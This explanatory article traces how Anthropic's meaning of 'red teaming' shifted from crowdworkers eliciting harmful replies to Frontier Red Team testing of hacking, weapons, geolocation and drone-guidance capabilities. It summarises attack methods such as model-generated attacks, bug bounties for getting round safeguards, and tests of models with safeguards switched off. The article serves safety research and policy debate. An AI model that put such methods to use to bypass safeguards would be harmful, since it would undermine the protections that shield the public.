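Finding a dangerous capability protects people only if the safeguards needed against it are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same Risk Report disclosed that Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for some contractors for eleven months, affecting 133 million conversations.

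### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. In April 2026 the Frontier Red Team published the results of a month of testing in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, which describes the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". On the same day, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

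Anthropic later added roughly 150 organisations in over 15 countries to the about 50 already in the project, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure*. Anthropic said at the time that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A program's owner and an attacker can both ask for help finding a weakness in it, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker may also block the owner.

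The team then extended this work to open-source software, the freely shared code on which many other programs depend. It launched OSS Scanner, a service that looks for weaknesses in the projects of maintainers who sign up. Anthropic also reports that the team used Claude to mathematically prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries within a few weeks. These projects aim to reduce the number of weaknesses an attacker could use, not only to measure risk.

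### Work with governments

Some tests require information that a private company should not have. To test Claude's knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. Government staff did the red teaming in a classified environment because they could not share secrets with Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had shared what it learned from testing for other weapons, and that the agency had adapted this to nuclear risks. The two later worked on safeguards too.

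Another partner, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has equipment that Anthropic lacks. It runs a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, on which researchers recreate known attacks to improve defences. In summer 2025 they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of tools and had it recreate an attack. They estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When one of the tools failed, Claude found another known method that worked. Defenders could use the time saved to test each repair by repeating the attack. The speed would also help attackers, though the experiment relied on tools that experts had built in advance.

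### Intelligence targeting and conventional weapons

In September 2026 the team published tests in two areas outside its usual focus on hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) examines whether models can identify and locate people from fragments of information, and whether they can write guidance software for drones. Both tasks have historically required scarce experts, and the cost of those experts' time has protected many people from surveillance.

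To test whether models could link accounts belonging to the same person, the researchers generated artificial social media posts from two fictional protest movements. Mythos Preview did best. It took about 11 minutes to assess a typical sample, which a person would need two and a half hours just to read. The posts were repetitive and not fully realistic, so the researchers use the results to compare models, not to estimate how well the models would do on real accounts.

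Other tests used real data. Models had to work out where people had taken photographs, and use anonymised Twitter posts from 2010 to work out where the users lived. In the drone tests, models wrote flight software, tried it in a simulator and revised it after each launch. The table compares four Claude models with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Median error on photographs | Median error on posts | Simulated drone launches that hit the target |
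|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 20.9 km | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26.4 km | 1.6% |

The two Mythos models located photographs far more accurately than the best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places. The players' median error was 151 kilometres. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images, taken from roads, and could look around within each scene.

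The models' results on written posts were much closer together, which suggests that the ability to locate people from their writing is already widespread. To check whether the models had memorised the old dataset, the researchers gave them only the users' pseudonyms, and none did better than guessing New York every time. At least one model reliably placed 8 percent of users within a kilometre of home, mostly because those users had mentioned details such as street names or university buildings.

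The drone results varied most with difficulty. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 percent of launches, but no model consistently solved the hardest settings. The tests ran in a simulator, which leaves out the hardware problems a real weapon would face. Anthropic uses them to track how quickly models are improving, not to show that the threat exists, because its investigators had already found people using Claude for such work. It has also added classifiers to block this kind of misuse.

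## How did Anthropic's use of "red team" change, and why?

In 2022, red teaming at Anthropic meant trying to get harmful replies from a chat model. By 2026, its Frontier Red Team was testing whether models could break into computer networks or write software for drones. Anthropic did not announce a new definition in the papers and posts that use the newer meaning, so the change is inferred from their wording and from which teams did the work.

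### The wording in 2022 and 2023

Ganguli and colleagues credit the 2022 dataset to two of Anthropic's research groups, Societal Impacts and Alignment. In their memo for policymakers, they describe people probing AI systems with inputs "designed to elicit harmful or problematic outputs", such as bomb-making instructions and hate speech. Red teaming therefore covered dangerous knowledge from the start, but only as one kind of harmful output.

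In its July 2023 post on the biology pilot, Anthropic distinguished the new work from its earlier research with crowdworkers. It said that models might gain abilities relevant to national security, and that testing for these took far more time and expertise. Anthropic called the work "frontier threats red teaming", after "frontier" models, the most advanced of their time, and was building a team to do it.

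Anthropic described this team in more detail in its statement to the UK government later that year. One part, *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, names six teams that study safety and social questions, including Alignment and Societal Impacts. A former UK government official who was not on any of these teams was leading the frontier threats work and "launching a new research team" to speed it up. The newer kind of red teaming therefore developed outside the groups that produced the 2022 dataset. But another part of the statement, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, still puts the 2022 paper and an outside contractor's tests for national security misuse under one heading.

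Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023) treats testing with crowdworkers and expert testing for national security as separate methods. Its first author, Deep Ganguli, had also co-led the 2022 study. The post ranks six kinds of evaluation by difficulty and puts the expert testing one step above the crowdworker testing. It introduces the expert testing with the words "Moving beyond crowdworkers", but the experts were still looking for "harmful outputs in domains relevant to national security". At this point, the subject and the testers had changed more than the definition of red teaming.

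In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic describes the new Frontier Red Team's work as modelling threats and consulting specialists, and doesn't mention provoking harmful outputs.

### The 2024 list of methods

In June 2024 Anthropic published *Challenges in red teaming AI systems*, an overview of the methods it had tried. Lazzaro (2024), in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*, reports that it grouped them under four headings:

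- Testing by specialists in a particular subject, including national security.
- Testing by other language models. One model generates attacks, and Anthropic trains a model on the results so that it resists similar attacks.
- Testing of models that handle more than text, such as images.
- Open-ended testing by crowdworkers or the public, including at organised events.

Anthropic therefore put the 2022 method and the Frontier Red Team's work under different headings in the same list, and presented them as having opposite strengths. Specialists can find subtle problems that others would miss, but their work is narrow, hard to scale and often finds isolated failures that reveal little about everyday use. Open-ended testing is broader but less deep.

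Specialist testing also covered topics outside national security. Moen (2024), in *Anthropic Explores Challenges and Methods in AI Red Teaming*, describes "Policy Vulnerability Testing", in which Anthropic and outside experts test models in depth on topics covered by its usage policy. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's AI red team methods a needed first step* links this method to topics such as election interference, extremism and hate speech. In Singapore, Anthropic worked with a government agency and a foundation to test models in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay.

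The overview also helps explain how a red team came to run so many capability evaluations. According to Moen, Anthropic described red teaming as a precursor to automated tests. An expert first probes a model by hand, then researchers turn the findings into questions or tasks that they can give to every new model. The people running these tests are still called a red team, although nobody needs to play the adversary anymore.

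### How the team describes itself

In March 2025 Anthropic presented the team's work as a source of early warning about national security risks. Anthropic also describes the blog the team started that year as research on what advanced models "mean for national security", covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems.

Some of the blog's first projects tested what a model could do, without an adversary trying to make it misbehave. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. In Project Fetch, researchers measured how much Claude helped staff perform complex tasks with a robot dog.

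By November 2026, the team's mission also included "prototyping defenses", according to Anthropic. Its page listed the OSS Scanner service and research on cryptographic proofs. In the older security sense of the term, a red team attacks and others, often called the blue team, defend, but the Frontier Red Team now does some of both.

The organisational split had also narrowed by then. In March 2026 Anthropic brought the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and its economics researchers together in a new Anthropic Institute, headed by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company who also co-wrote the 2022 paper. However, the Frontier Red Team still looks for the limits of what models can do, while Societal Impacts studies how people use them.

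### The two kinds of work compared

| | 2022 study | Frontier Red Team |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | Paid crowdworkers | Specialists, or the model itself in hacking tests |
| Which version of the model? | Twelve research models, with and without safety measures | Often one with reduced refusals or with the public product's safeguards off |
| What question do they ask? | Can people get it to say something harmful? | What can it do, or help someone do? |
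| What counts as success? | The worker judges that the AI said something bad | The model completes the task or improves people's results |
| What do they produce? | Transcripts, ratings and training data | Test scores, expert assessments and trial defences |
| What does Anthropic publish? | The method and 38,961 attacks | Scores and summaries, without sensitive details |
| What decision follows? | How to train a safer model | What protections a model needs and who can use it |

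The biggest difference is that in 2022 people attacked the model, whereas in a hacking test the model attacks a practice target. In these tests the model normally lacks the released version's cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

This also changes what a result means. If a red team succeeded in 5 percent of its attempts, that would mean in a test like the 2022 study that the model usually avoided giving a harmful reply, but in a hacking test it could mean that the model was too weak to complete most of the tasks. A new way around the safety training could quickly overturn the first result, while changing the second would take a more capable model or better tools for the existing one.

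### Did the term move or branch?

Anthropic's use of "red team" arguably shifted from testing for harmful outputs, as in the 2022 definition, to testing for dangerous capabilities, as in the Frontier Red Team's descriptions of itself. The team's name also affects how outsiders use the term. Fox Business, which published Revell's article on Logan Graham's call for safety standards, called him Anthropic's "frontier red team leader" in one summary and its "red team leader" in another. A reader of the second summary could easily assume that Anthropic's red teaming consists entirely of capability testing.

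The other reading, which has stronger evidence, is that the term gained a new meaning while keeping the old one. In October 2023, after the biology pilot, Anthropic still relied mainly on crowdworkers for human evaluations and encouraged them to red team its models for harmful outputs. The 2024 list also included crowdworkers, policy testing and automated attacks.

Anthropic also uses the term for testing the safeguards on its public models. In February 2026 it wrote that it was continually red teaming these safeguards, including through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways around them (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of developing stronger internal red teaming of its safeguards. Like the crowdworkers, these testers try to get a model to produce something it shouldn't, but they focus on more dangerous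 material.

In the same October update, Anthropic also reported that it had "red-teamed" its arguments that its models are aligned, meaning that the models behave as intended. Here the term referred to testing reasoning rather than a model. The term has therefore gained new meanings while keeping its first one, even though the Frontier Red Team works mostly on capabilities.

### Why national security became a focus

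The best-documented reason for the change is the need for expertise. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had already suggested bringing in specialist organisations, and they noted that the red team for DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, consisted of experts chosen for their fields. By July 2023, Anthropic thought that testing a single subject properly would take experts more than 100 hours.

The need for expertise explains why Anthropic changed who did the testing better than it explains why the subject changed, because other subjects need expertise too. For example, most American crowdworkers don't know enough to judge whether a reply is offensive to Tamil speakers in Singapore. Anthropic chose national security for its new team because it expected models to become dangerous in that area, and because the possible harm was so severe.

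On July 21, 2023, the White House announced commitments by AI companies that included "internal and external security testing" of their systems, with biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of the risks. Anthropic published its account of the pilot five days later and cited the commitments in the opening paragraph. The pilot had already been running for about six months, so the commitments cannot have prompted it. They probably had more effect on how Anthropic presented the work and on its decision to expand it. Anthropic also influenced the commitments, having argued for them before joining.

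Another reason was that governments already knew the subject. In the same post, Anthropic called national security an area governments are "naturally familiar with" and where they could work with AI developers. Security agencies employ people who understand biological weapons and have secure ways to discuss them. This met a need the 2022 researchers had felt when they had to decide whether to release their data without a neutral forum to consult.

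The work also suited Anthropic's plans to build more powerful models. In 2025 the company argued that the team "helps us move faster, not slower", because preparing tests and thresholds in advance let it build those models with confidence. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. That is a good reason to want outsiders to check the tests, though it doesn't mean the tests are wrong.

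### From publishing attacks to withholding findings

The 2022 paper argues for openness about red teaming results. Ganguli and colleagues observe that most organisations have strong reasons to keep the results private, because the material is offensive and may embarrass them. They argue that researchers will struggle to warn others about the risks of future systems if nobody publishes. They wanted to change these incentives and build shared norms for releasing results, and published their own attacks partly to set an example.

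Less than a year later, Anthropic called the details of its biology findings "highly sensitive" and published only the general conclusions. It briefed governments and other AI developers privately and began testing a procedure for developers to report such risks to one another.

The two decisions can be reconciled. The 2022 paper called for sharing results only when this was "safe and beneficial", and expected the problem to get worse as more capable models revealed worse harms. Publishing a transcript full of insults gives an attacker little that they couldn't write themselves. But an expert's record of which weapons questions a model answered correctly could help even someone without access to the model, because the expert has already separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

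Secrecy can make it hard even for Anthropic to fix the problems that red teaming finds. Anthropic explained in October 2023 that some tests needed people with security clearances, who might be unable to tell its researchers what they had found. The tests also carried a legal risk, because a model might produce information that the law restricts. Anthropic asked for a "safe harbor", a legal protection that would let companies run such tests with governments and outside experts.

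When data isn't published, outsiders lose the chance to find mistakes in it. Chehbouni and colleagues could audit the preference data only because Anthropic had published it. Nobody outside a small group can examine the 2023 biology transcripts in the same way.

Anthropic has since become somewhat more open again about its red teaming. The Frontier Red Team models its blog on the informal research updates of other Anthropic teams, and hopes it will be useful to policymakers, civil society and other researchers (Anthropic). The team can publish scores and methods without releasing the dangerous answers. Anthropic also keeps some information about its defences private. It redacts the public version of its safety roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full text to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

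### Is the term too vague?

Because "red teaming" has so many meanings, saying that a company red teamed a model reveals little about what the company tested. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) makes this objection to US policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for guidelines on red teaming, an idea the paper calls "strikingly vague" when described so generally. The order's definition, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), covers harmful or discriminatory outputs and the risks of misuse.

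The industry's definition is just as broad. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from a group that represents leading AI developers, covers the search for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. It also acknowledges a "lack of clarity" about what the term means. Under such definitions, a company that had asked crowdworkers to provoke insults from a model could truthfully say it had done red teaming, even if it had never tested whether the model would help with weapons.

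The meaning of "red teaming" matters most when rules depend on it. Lazzaro reports that the executive order required developers of high-risk models to share all their red teaming results with the government. It also required NIST to write rigorous standards for the testing, but NIST had not published them by June 2024. Officials could therefore receive results from two companies with no reliable way to compare them.

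The best reply is that red teaming is a broad method and needs some freedom to be useful. A strict definition could reduce it to a checklist, which would miss problems that nobody had thought to list. The 2022 study left its instructions open for this reason. On this view, companies should keep the term and publish the details. Ahmad and colleagues treat the choice of testers and their access as basic design decisions, and a developer could report both without revealing anything dangerous.

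Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. It called red teaming "more art than science" in 2023, and the next year it recommended funding NIST to develop technical standards and creating a certification process for professional red teams. After a workshop in December 2024, CSET found that evaluation methods still lagged behind changes in AI and called for more rigorous red teaming. The reply therefore justifies the method, but it doesn't justify relying on a company's claim to have red teamed its model when the company gives no details.

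### Does security crowd out everyday harms?

Critics also worry that a focus on weapons and hacking draws attention away from harms people already face, such as discrimination and harassment. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces public red teaming of generative AI both to the work of security professionals, which has roots in the military and cybersecurity, and to public issues such as content moderation. The 2022 study was closer to content moderation. Discrimination and hate speech were among its most common subjects, but neither is one of the Frontier Red Team's stated areas of work.

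In Anthropic's defence, a specialised team doesn't have to cover everything if other teams cover the rest. Policy testing deals with subjects such as hate speech, and the older Societal Impacts team is still active. In November 2026, Anthropic's research pages listed 30 posts by Societal Impacts and 38 by the Frontier Red Team. These counts don't measure how much Anthropic tests for everyday harms, because Societal Impacts mostly studies how AI affects people and does not specialise in attacking models.

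Going back to the 2022 method would not be enough to fill any gap. All of its workers lived in the United States. Ganguli and colleagues report that of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 identified as white and none was under 25. According to Moen, Anthropic acknowledged two years later that most red teaming still took place in English and from an American perspective. Testing for everyday harms also requires specialists, including people who know the language and community in question, and the Singapore project was an attempt to involve them.
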